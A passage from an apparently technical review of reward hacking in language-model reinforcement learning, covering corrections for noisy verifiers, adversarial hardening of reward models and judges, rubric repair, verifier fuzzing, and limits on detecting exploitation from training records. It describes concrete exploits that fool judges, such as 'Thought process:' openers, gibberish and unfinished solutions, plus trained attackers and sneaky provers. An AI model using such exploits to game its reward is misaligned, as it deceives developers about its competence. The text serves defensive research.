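Choosing the amount of noise is harder, because the paper's formula for the best scale, $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, assumes normally distributed errors. In the example above, where the errors are rare and large, the formula gives a scale of 0.007. At that scale, the overrated responses would win almost every time if there were enough candidates.

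### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random, a developer can estimate how often they occur and adjust the rewards. As explained earlier, with a false positive rate of $a$ and a false negative rate of $b$, the expected proxy reward is $a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$. Solving for the true reward gives the backward correction:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1 - a - b}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, an accepted response gets $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$ and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7 \approx -0.14$. The verifier accepts 80 per cent of correct responses, so their average reward is $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$. It accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, so their average is $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0$. These averages are right, but individual rewards vary widely when the verifier is poor. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, an accepted response gets 6 and a rejected one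 gets −4.

GRPO cancels this correction because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by a positive constant leaves the group-normalised advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues either do the same or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards.

Without that division, the corrected advantage is the ordinary one divided by $1-a-b$. The correction gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, but it doesn't change which responses training favours. A developer could get the same balance by weakening the penalty, so some of the published gains may depend little on knowing the error rates.

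El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of two reward models on a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, using correct answers and copies with altered numbers. Correcting for these errors raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent with one reward model and from 64.0 to 68.5 per cent with the other. Qwen3-0.6B gained about 2.3 points with each. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53 per cent of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. In a test with artificial noise, Llama reached 71.0 per cent when trained with the correction, compared with 65.7 per cent when trained on perfect rewards. The correction can't supply more information than perfect rewards do, so it probably helped by changing the balance between the reward and the penalty.

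El Mansouri and colleagues' GRPO results are also less certain than they look. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5 per cent without correction, 72.8 per cent with only the rewards corrected, and 79.1 per cent with the standard deviation corrected too. By their analysis, GRPO cancels a correction to the rewards alone, so the first two runs should have been equivalent. The researchers nevertheless take the drop to 72.8 per cent as evidence that both corrections are necessary. If chance or implementation details can produce that 3.7-point gap, they could also produce the full correction's smaller gain over no correction.

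### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues' forward correction multiplies the gradient by $b$ for an accepted response and by $b - 1$ for a rejected one, so it avoids dividing by a small number. With the first pair of error rates above, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$ for a correct response and $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$ for a wrong one. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong responses without directly reinforcing correct ones, and the correct ones gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

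The method needs only the false negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by sending a random sample of rejected responses to a second verifier. For instance, if a rule accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, and a small language model overturns eight of 40 sampled rejections, the estimated number of false negatives is 80, and the rate is $80/(600 + 80)$, or about 12 per cent. The calculation assumes that everything the rule accepts is correct and the second verifier is right. Averaging over recent steps lets the estimate follow changes in the policy.

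Cai and colleagues compared several ways of using a rule-based checker and a small verifier. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | Starting model | Rule only | Small verifier only | Rule, with some rejections rechecked | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
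| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone. When each policy had eight attempts at a problem, the gain disappeared for the smaller Qwen-Math model and for Llama.

It isn't clear that the estimated error rate produced these gains. The two weights differ from ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 only by a constant, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but say the constant still matters in small samples with clipping. The correction also changes which groups affect training. A group of eight rejected responses has no effect under GRPO, but the correction gives each response a weight of −0.8. This may also explain why accuracy hardly changed when they deliberately supplied the wrong false negative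 rate.

### Where the corrections fail

Both corrections assume that the verifier makes errors at the same rate everywhere. Cai and colleagues tested them with a verifier that rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. Average accuracy was 17.6 per cent without correction, 31.2 per cent with the backward correction and 31.9 per cent with the forward correction. But the false positives in this test were still random, so the policy could not learn a trigger that reliably produced them.

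Wrong reference answers are harder to handle. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced references with the model's own answers, which they had confirmed were wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed in this setting even with the true error rates.

An average error rate hides differences between questions. Suppose 20 per cent of the references are wrong, and on those questions 60 per cent of the wrong responses match the reference. The verifier rejects every correct response to these questions, so $1-a-b = 1 - 0.6 - 1 = -0.6$, and training favours the reference's wrong answer. If the policy is equally accurate on all questions, the overall rates are $a = 0.12$ and $b = 0.2$, which look harmless. The backward correction then raises the reward for matching a wrong reference from 1 to 1.29. In Zhu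 and Kang's study, checking the references again was the only remedy that worked.

Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. On the hard prompt with the trigger phrase, the starting policy's false positive rate is about 1 per cent, so the backward correction would barely change the rewards. Re-estimating the rate as the phrase spreads wouldn't help either, because both corrections give every accepted response to a prompt the same weight, so they can't separate a correct answer from a wrong one that contains the phrase. A proof covered later shows more generally that the verifier's own record can't guarantee a correction.

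## Can the estimator be hardened, and does the hardening last?

Changes to the training algorithm can't separate a correct answer from an exploit that the estimator reliably accepts, so the estimator has to change. Hardening usually means collecting inputs that the estimator wrongly accepts, labelling them as wrong and retraining on them. The retrained estimator may reject bad answers in general, or only the ones it was retrained on.

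### Training an attacker

Exploits are rare in ordinary preference data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, obtain them by training a language model to attack the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, also has to identify poor responses without paying people to read each one, so it uses the score of a second reward model. Let $R_1$ be the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second model, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $R_1$ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacker's reward is

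$$R_1 - \lambda R_2.$$

A response below that threshold always earns less. Setting the weight $\lambda$ well above 1 (the researchers tried 8, 10 and 12) stops the attacker from settling for good responses that one model merely scores higher than the other does. For example, if a good response scores 4 and 1, and a poor one scores 1 and −2, both earn 3 with $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 10$, the good response earns −6 and the poor one 21. In a test with a gold judge, 92.9 per cent of attacks succeeded with the full method, 16.4 per cent with equal weights and none without the threshold.

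Adv-RM keeps the attacks that pass the threshold and on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual. It pairs each attack with an ordinary response that scored above average and labels the attack as rejected. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined set. A new attacker then targets the new reward model. After two rounds of this process, the attacks stopped working.

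The label "poor" is an inference from the second reward model, so the researchers checked it. Among ordinary responses, disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with the gold judge's score (−0.05), but among the attacker's responses the correlation was −0.70. They also attacked three leading reward models and had four annotators compare 50 pairs of responses for each method, without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave it the higher score and the annotators preferred the other response. For comparison, the last column uses an ordinary policy that had trained for three times as long as it should have:

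| Reward model | Trained attacker | Overtrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Each model had its own flaw. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a developer can't harden a reward model using exploits found in other models. The method also misses any response that both reward models overrate, a weakness it shares with ensembles.

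### What the policy gains from a hardened reward model

Bukharin and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B policies against ordinary and hardened reward models of the same size. The policies trained against hardened models kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In the experiment with a gold judge, the best of them was only slightly better than the best policy trained against an ordinary model. The benefit is mostly a wider margin for error, which is valuable to a developer who doesn't know when to stop training.

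A standard test would hardly have revealed the difference, since the reward model's score on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. The evaluation of the policies also has a weakness, because it relied on other models as judges. One of these judges, Llama 405B, recognised only 24 per cent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as worse responses, while people recognised 83 per cent.

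Performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial examples and fell with more, probably because the attacker's responses were too similar to one another. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, and training the two attackers took 384 of the 672. A method that uses much less compute, which adds comparisons with random responses to other prompts, was a strong competitor, although policies trained with it were less stable.

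### Labelling unfinished answers as wrong

Some exploits are so simple that a developer can write training examples for them without an attacker. To harden a judge against empty openers such as "Thought process:", Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write a reasoned solution to each question and kept only the first sentence, which usually introduces a solution without giving any of it. They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to the original 160,000 responses, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the result. None of the sentences matched the phrases later used for testing.

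The resulting judges, called Master-RM, accepted almost none of the ten worthless responses. On the open-ended NaturalReasoning questions, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the original data accepted "Thought process:" 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for the hardened version. The hardened judge still agreed closely with human graders (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it had not simply become stricter.

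Protection against openers did not extend to every short exploit. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, ran the search described earlier, which finds short strings that a judge itself considers likely as text. They tried strings found on other models against both of the judges just compared. The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least one string worked as a complete answer:

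| Test set | Original training data | With unfinished answers added |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MATH | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| GSM8K | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| General subjects | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The 20,000 extra examples made almost no difference here. But neither judge was very vulnerable, and neither accepted any of the genuine wrong solutions when the researchers appended the strings to them.

### Fine-tuning on the strings that a search finds

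Li and colleagues also used the strings as training data. For each judge, they built 10,000 examples. Half contained correct answers in untidy formats, which the judge should accept. The other half, which it should reject, contained bare strings, realistic wrong answers, and strings embedded in plausible solutions. They fine-tuned the judges with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. On strings found with other model families, the false positive rate of a Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters fell from 98.3 to 0.4 per cent, and it still accepted 99.9 per cent of correct answers.

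They then used the judge as the only reward for a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 500 problems from MATH. Each condition had ten runs of 500 steps, and each run produced 8,000 responses:

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 |
| Share of accepted responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
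| Policy's true accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 | 0 |
| Runs ending with responses under 30 words | 5 | 2 |

A few disastrous runs inflate the first mean, so the medians Gupta and Joshi report describe the typical run better. By median, the hardened judge still produced about a quarter as many false positives as the original. On GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the hardened one. Most of the original judge's false positives were empty responses. Across both datasets, these fell from 11,594 to 74, although the fine-tuning had targeted strings rather than empty responses.

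A new search on the hardened judges found no string that fooled them, but 3,954 new strings found on two other models still fooled Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, after hardening. They succeeded 31 per cent of the time after simple fine-tuning, and 12 per cent after training that gave equal weight to nine types of string. A judge can therefore resist everything it would generate itself and still be fooled by text that another model would write. The training runs can't show whether a policy would find these strings, because the small policy never exploited Omni-Judge even without hardening.

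The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Omni-Judge on different selections from the same pool and tested it on strings from other model families:

| Strings used for hardening | Wrong responses accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 100.0% |
| 5, each of a different type | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 4.0% | 100.0% |
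| The 10 that fooled it most often | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 50, mostly of two types | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each type | 10.0% | 100.0% |

Hardening against the ten most successful strings made the judge far worse on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on strings from the training pool would have missed this, because the false positive rate on those strings was 1.3 per cent. The two failures are too large to ignore, although the exact ranking is uncertain because each row comes from a single fine-tuning run.

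### Limiting extreme scores

A developer can also make a reward model more robust without collecting exploits. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual training objective, which depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Scores of 2 and 1 fit a comparison as well as 102 and 101, so the objective doesn't keep scores in a sensible range.

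One study found that ordinary training makes the size of a reward model's embeddings vary too much, and it attributes overoptimisation to this variation. Its remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty whenever the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. A very high score therefore raises the penalty unless other scores offset it. This limits extreme scores only indirectly, because a pair of scores such as 100 and −100 adds up to zero and isn't penalised.

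The method raised accuracy by more than 5 per cent on difficult preference comparisons. A policy trained against the regularised reward model wrote responses that were 40 per cent shorter and had a 7 per cent higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. This fits a reward model that rewards padding less. The policy was trained with the RLOO algorithm, and the benefit could be smaller under GRPO, which already limits the effect of extreme scores. The penalty also can't correct an exploit whose score is wrong but not extreme.

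### Repairing the reward model before the policy

A policy can write something harmful that its reward model scores highly. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for such joint failures in safety training. An attacking model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt that disguises a harmful request. It also writes one harmful and one safe response. The policy answers the prompt, a judge rates the answer for harm, and the reward model scores the responses. Combinations that expose a failure become more likely in later attacks.

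ARES first repairs the reward model using the cases it got wrong, then trains the policy against the repaired version. If the policy were trained first, it would learn from rewards that still favour some harmful answers. ARES also mixes in ordinary helpfulness data and harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the policy doesn't learn to refuse everything.

They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 75 to 95 per cent, compared with 88 per cent after training on a much larger general safety dataset. Repairing only the policy gave 86 per cent, though with fewer attack prompts. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 7 to 10 per cent.

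The share of attacks that exposed a failure fell from 63.5 per cent in the first round to 4.3 per cent in the second. This is the most encouraging sign in these studies that hardening can last, but ARES draws its attacks from a fixed list of components, and Liang and colleagues exclude specialised attacks such as strings of odd characters. They also warn that ARES can't find harms its judge misses. And ARES searches for dangerous prompts, whereas a policy exploiting its reward can't control the prompts and searches for responses instead.

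### Patching a rubric

A rubric can be repaired by editing its text, without retraining the judge. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical tasks, with rubrics that a language model writes. Before the policy trains on a task, an adversary reads the rubric and writes the most useless answer it can that still satisfies the criteria. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.20 higher than the adversary's, the rubric needs repair.

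The repair step proposes new criteria and keeps only those that score the honest answer higher than the exploit. For example, one question was about preventing stroke in an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The original rubric gave full credit to answers that miscounted the points for age in a standard risk score and recommended a reduced drug dose without justification. New criteria penalised both errors, and the average reward for the policy's responses fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

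After the first patch, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84 per cent, though it can "win" with a score below the honest answer's. The exploits' average advantage over the honest answer fell from 0.43 before repair to 0.01 after the accepted repairs. Part of this fall reflects selection, because the system adopts a rewrite only if a new attack does less well against it. Even so, training does little to favour an exploit that scores no better than honest work.

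The policy also improved. On HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks written by doctors, a 9-billion-parameter policy scored 0.424 when it trained on tasks and rubrics written to fixed instructions. Most of the gain came from revising those instructions in response to training results, which raised the score to 0.506. Adding the adversary raised it to 0.533.

Dai and colleagues had a language model classify 12,147 exploits that remained or arose during training. In a third of them, the answer satisfied the rubric but also contained wrong or unsafe claims that no criterion penalised. Another 29 per cent relied on loosely worded criteria, such as one that credits any mention of a topic. Missing requirements accounted for 1 per cent or less, so rubric writers should put more effort into penalising false statements than into listing more required content.

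Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which a policy is supposed to infer a general rule but can earn the reward by listing the right label for each object. A verifier that also tested the answer on an equivalent puzzle with a different surface form, where a general rule still works but a list of labels fails, kept the proxy reward close to the true reward throughout training.

### Updating the judge alongside the policy

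Hardening an estimator before policy training prepares it for the exploits that researchers have found so far. Another approach is to keep training the estimator as the policy changes. As evidence for this approach, Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that lost accuracy during reinforcement learning because it stayed fixed.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) update a reward model at every step of the policy's training on mathematics problems. The reward model scores each response by comparing it with the reference answer, and the policy takes an ordinary GRPO step. The reward model then trains on one pair of responses per problem, one correct and one wrong. The correct response is one from the policy that a rule-based checker accepts. Another language model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer doesn't match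 the reference.

Cooper uses its rule-based checker mainly to find correct answers, because such checkers rarely accept wrong ones. It reports a small gain in the policy's average accuracy, 0.54 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The design has two gaps. If the rule accepts none of the responses to a problem, the reward model learns nothing from that problem. These are mostly hard problems, and Lyu and colleagues found that policies are most likely to exploit a judge on hard problems. The wrong examples are also complete solutions with altered answers, so the reward model never trains on the policy's own exploits. If the policy starts writing only "Thought process:", Cooper has no direct way to label that response as wrong.

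*RL Tango* (2025), by Zha and colleagues, trains the verifier by reinforcement learning as well. The verifier comments on each step of a solution, then gives a final verdict, and is rewarded when the verdict matches the known answer. It can therefore learn to give feedback on individual steps without human labels for them.

Prover-verifier games train the estimator against an opponent. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's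 solutions, but worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. The game needs known answers to determine which solutions are wrong, so it doesn't extend to general reward modelling, as Bukharin and colleagues point out.

### How two learners can settle on a shared error

All three methods use known answers to train the verifier. Without them, a policy and a verifier can reinforce each other's mistakes. Suppose that the verifier always accepts correct answers, and that the policy has begun to write a wrong answer with a persuasive phrase. A share $q$ of these wrong answers gets a trusted label. The rest get a label from a source that the phrase also fools, such as another judge. If the verifier learns to accept the phrase as often as its labels do, then

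$$P(\text{accept the phrase}) = 1 - q,$$

and a correct answer earns $q$ more on average than the phrase does.

When $q$ is zero, the wrong answer earns as much as the correct one. The policy receives the full reward and the verifier's outputs match all its labels, so training doesn't push either to change, and both training curves look perfect. If a tenth of the labels are trusted, correct answers earn 0.1 more than wrong ones, so the policy can recover if it still produces any correct answers. But if the verifier always gives the more common verdict, it will accept the phrase every time until half the labels are trusted.

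Errors in the trusted source spread in the same way. If Cooper used the rule mentioned earlier that accepts some off-by-one answers, it would teach the reward model to accept the same mistakes. A verifier updated only on recent responses may also lose its resistance to an exploit that the policy has abandoned, and the policy can then return to that exploit. Adv-RM reduces this risk by keeping the earlier attacks and retraining from scratch on the full collection.

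### Can defence keep up?

Attempts to harden Go programs give a reason to doubt that hardening lasts. Researchers had trained attackers that beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, largely by making it misjudge stones arranged in a ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the ring.

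Go should be an easy case for defence, because the rules determine who has won and a program can play millions of practice games. A reward model for essays has neither advantage. Given the Go results, Adv-RM's success after two rounds shows only that one kind of attacker with a limited budget could find no more exploits, not that none remained.

Larger models are not automatically safer, as the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter reward model showed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, reports that size alone did not consistently help, but that larger models learned more from each adversarial example and then resisted new attacks better. At the sizes studied, extra computing power still helped attackers more than defenders, although the trend suggested this might eventually reverse.

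Giving a judge more computation can also help. OpenAI researchers found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that many attacks on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often when the models had longer to think, and sometimes almost never. Some attacks still worked, particularly where the instructions were ambiguous. The experiment tested outside attackers and did not train a policy against the models. Liu and colleagues did train policies against reasoning judges, and one policy learned to fool both its judge and the stronger gold judge by inventing rules.

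### How a training policy differs from an attacker

These comparisons may be too pessimistic, because a policy in training doesn't deliberately look for the estimator's mistakes. Training reinforces whatever high-scoring responses the policy happens to write, and the policy normally starts from fluent, reasonable answers. In the experiments on reward models, overtrained policies produced successful attacks about a fifth as often as the trained attackers did, and many of their other responses were good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. Two of the eight biases that Wang and colleagues added to a judge went undiscovered. An estimator that a determined attacker can always beat might therefore be good enough for a training run of limited length.

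But a policy also produces outputs that an attacker doesn't try. The strings Li and colleagues found by search fooled a judge called General-Verifier on less than 4 per cent of questions in each of four test sets. When they used the same judge as a reward, all five training runs collapsed. The policy submitted solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge made up the missing answer and approved it. The search covered only short strings, so it never tested an unfinished solution. A process reward model described earlier similarly resisted gradient attacks and then failed in training.

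A defence therefore needs to be tested during reinforcement learning, but few have been. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives in this way, each on one task or a few models. The review mostly excludes reward models trained on human preferences, so the count omits work such as Adv-RM. Master-RM's near-zero error rates come only from fixed test sets. Li and colleagues ran ten seeds for each condition, but their main comparison used one small policy and one judge.

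## How can exploitation be detected and corrected during training?

The training reward rises whether the policy is learning the task or exploiting the estimator, so a developer needs another way to tell the difference. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and finds that researchers validate them by comparing their verdicts with human labels, searching for inputs that the verifier misjudges, or training a policy and measuring how good it is. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a full training run the gold standard for evaluating reward models, but too expensive for routine use. The other two checks are cheap enough to do before training starts.

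### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for mathematics answers, short Python programs and tool calls, which are structured requests from an AI agent to another program. Ray's system starts from tasks with known solutions and alters them to produce responses, each labelled as correct or incorrect. It runs every response through a permissive verifier and a stricter one, saves both verdicts and calculates error rates from these records. A wrong response that only the permissive verifier accepts is a candidate exploit.

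The alterations target ordinary programming mistakes. A mathematics response might mention the right number early but end with a different answer. A tool call might have all the required fields but the wrong values, and a program might print the expected output without computing it.

Ray's deliberately faulty verifiers accepted 83 per cent of the wrong mathematics responses, 87 per cent of the wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Because Ray planted the faults, these rates don't show how faulty real verifiers are, but the experiment is more informative about repairs. Requiring a marked final answer cut the accepted wrong mathematics responses from 100 to 28 out of 120. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining 28. For tool calls, checking the values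 as well as the field names helped most.

Ray also tested existing software, including the open-source checker math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer asked for. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct responses. A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. An error rate of zero therefore means little unless the verifier could process the inputs.

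In a simple simulation, an algorithm chose among fixed response templates using only the faulty mathematics verifier's reward. Its average reward reached 0.97, although only 17 per cent of its responses were correct. The templates included ready-made exploits, so the simulation is weak evidence of how soon a language model would find one. To estimate that, a developer can measure how often the starting policy writes each exploit, as Lyu and colleagues did.

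### Why reward-model benchmarks predict so little

Developers often compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark of paired responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, note that higher scores on such benchmarks have not brought matching improvements when the reward models are used. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it.

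Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for benchmark designs that predict better. They first measured overoptimisation directly, using best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 1,024 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems. Let $f(x)$ be the fitted curve for the true reward at distance $x$ from the starting policy, $g(x)$ the curve for the proxy reward, and $k$ the largest distance tested. The degree of overoptimisation is

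$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

It is zero if the curves coincide. If $f(x) = x(1-0.2x)$, $g(x) = x(1-0.1x)$ and $k = 2.4$, it is about 0.24.

Across 14 reward models, $\gamma$ was closely related to the accuracy of policies trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. But measuring it takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tested how well 16 cheaper designs predict it. The table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores explains, for six of them:

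| Correct responses | Wrong responses | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 before training on human feedback | 0.03 |
| One that GPT-4o rewrote | One by GPT-4 before training on human feedback | 0.18 |
| One that GPT-4o rewrote | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One that GPT-4o rewrote | Three restyled versions of one response | 0.21 |
| One that GPT-4o rewrote | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
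| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The original RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well by relying on length and style. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing several correct responses with several wrong ones, taken from many models and alike in everything except correctness. Similarly, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that on a fixed budget, adding responses per prompt helps more than adding prompts.

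Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only for its fit with $\gamma$. One design had an $r^2$ of nearly 0.9 with $\gamma$ but only 0.74 with the results of PPO training, for which another design exceeded 0.83. Small differences between the best designs may also be due to chance, because the comparison used 14 reward models and one subject.

### How acceptance rises while correctness falls

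Even a good benchmark can't include everything a policy will write later. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens during training. It defines $p$ as the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ as the share of accepted responses that are wrong (earlier formulas used these letters for other quantities). If the verifier accepts every correct response, the share of all responses that are correct is $p(1-q)$.

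The average reward is $p$, which doesn't depend on $q$. An invented run shows how the two can come apart:

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, $p$ | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong share of accepted responses, $q$ | 30% | 60% |
| Correct, $p(1-q)$ | 42% | 36% |
| Wrong but accepted, $pq$ | 18% | 54% |

Writing a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

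The left side is the loss from errors making up a larger share of accepted responses, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance. If $p$ is 0.8, $q$ is 0.5 and acceptance is rising by 2 percentage points per step, correctness falls when $q$ rises by more than 1.25 percentage points per step.

To find out when $q$ grows, Moya and colleagues use its log-odds, $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which rises and falls with $q$. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the parameter changes that most steeply raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses respectively. Then

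$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The term with $q$ is the hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so this term is never negative and grows as errors become more common. The other term, the leakage, can have either sign, and is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, a policy might learn to end with a confident line, which helps correct solutions but helps wild guesses even more.

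For the three-option policy from the second section, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so errors become more likely relative to correct answers only if $q$ exceeds one half, which agrees with the earlier formula. A neural network shares parameters among responses, which can change this threshold.

Moya and colleagues tested the equation on contextual bandits, simulated tasks in which a policy picks one response to each prompt from a fixed list. The starting acceptance rate was two thirds, the initial leakage was −1 and the initial hack bias was $4q$, so $q$ should grow at first if it starts above 0.25. When $q$ started at 0.1, acceptance and correctness rose together. When it started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when it started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

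They then kept $p$ and $q$ at the same starting values and changed only the rejected responses. With a leakage of +1, correctness began to fall early in training. With −1 it fell later, and with −3 it kept rising. Knowing $p$ and $q$ exactly is therefore not enough to predict whether correctness will fall.

### Why the training record can't settle it

In practice, a developer can see $p$ but not $q$. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record alone is guaranteed to find the errors, even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and gradient.

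A verifier might accept two answers to a prompt, A and B, when only one is correct. Consider two training runs, one where A is correct and one where B is, that start with the same policy and use the same random choices. At the first step, both policies would write the same response and receive the same verdict, so both would make the same update. This would repeat at every later step, so the two training records would be identical.

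A monitor that reads only the record must give the same output in both runs. If it flags B as wrong, the flag is correct in one run and mistaken in the other. It also can't detect whether there are any errors, because training would produce the same record if A and B were both correct. Randomising the monitor doesn't help, and neither does collecting more verdicts from the same verifier.

Correction faces the same obstacle. An update should make errors rarer without making correct responses rarer, so it should lower the probability of B if A is correct, but not if B is correct. KL penalties and other methods that use only the policy and the verdicts therefore can't guarantee that only errors become rarer.

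The proof assumes a fixed yes-or-no verifier with no false negatives, and a developer who knows nothing else about which accepted responses are correct. Allowing false negatives wouldn't help the monitor, because it would only have more possibilities to distinguish. The growth equation also assumes a fixed set of prompts, exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

The result rules out a guarantee, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. A developer who knows that "Thought process:" doesn't answer any question can reject it as incorrect. Warning signs such as a sudden drop in response length are useful because developers also know roughly what an honest attempt looks like.

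The policy's internal activity can also help detect exploitation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared eight responses that exploited a reward model with eight normal ones and found clear differences in the policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. Someone still has to establish which responses are exploits before these differences can be used as a signal.

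### Projected audit correction

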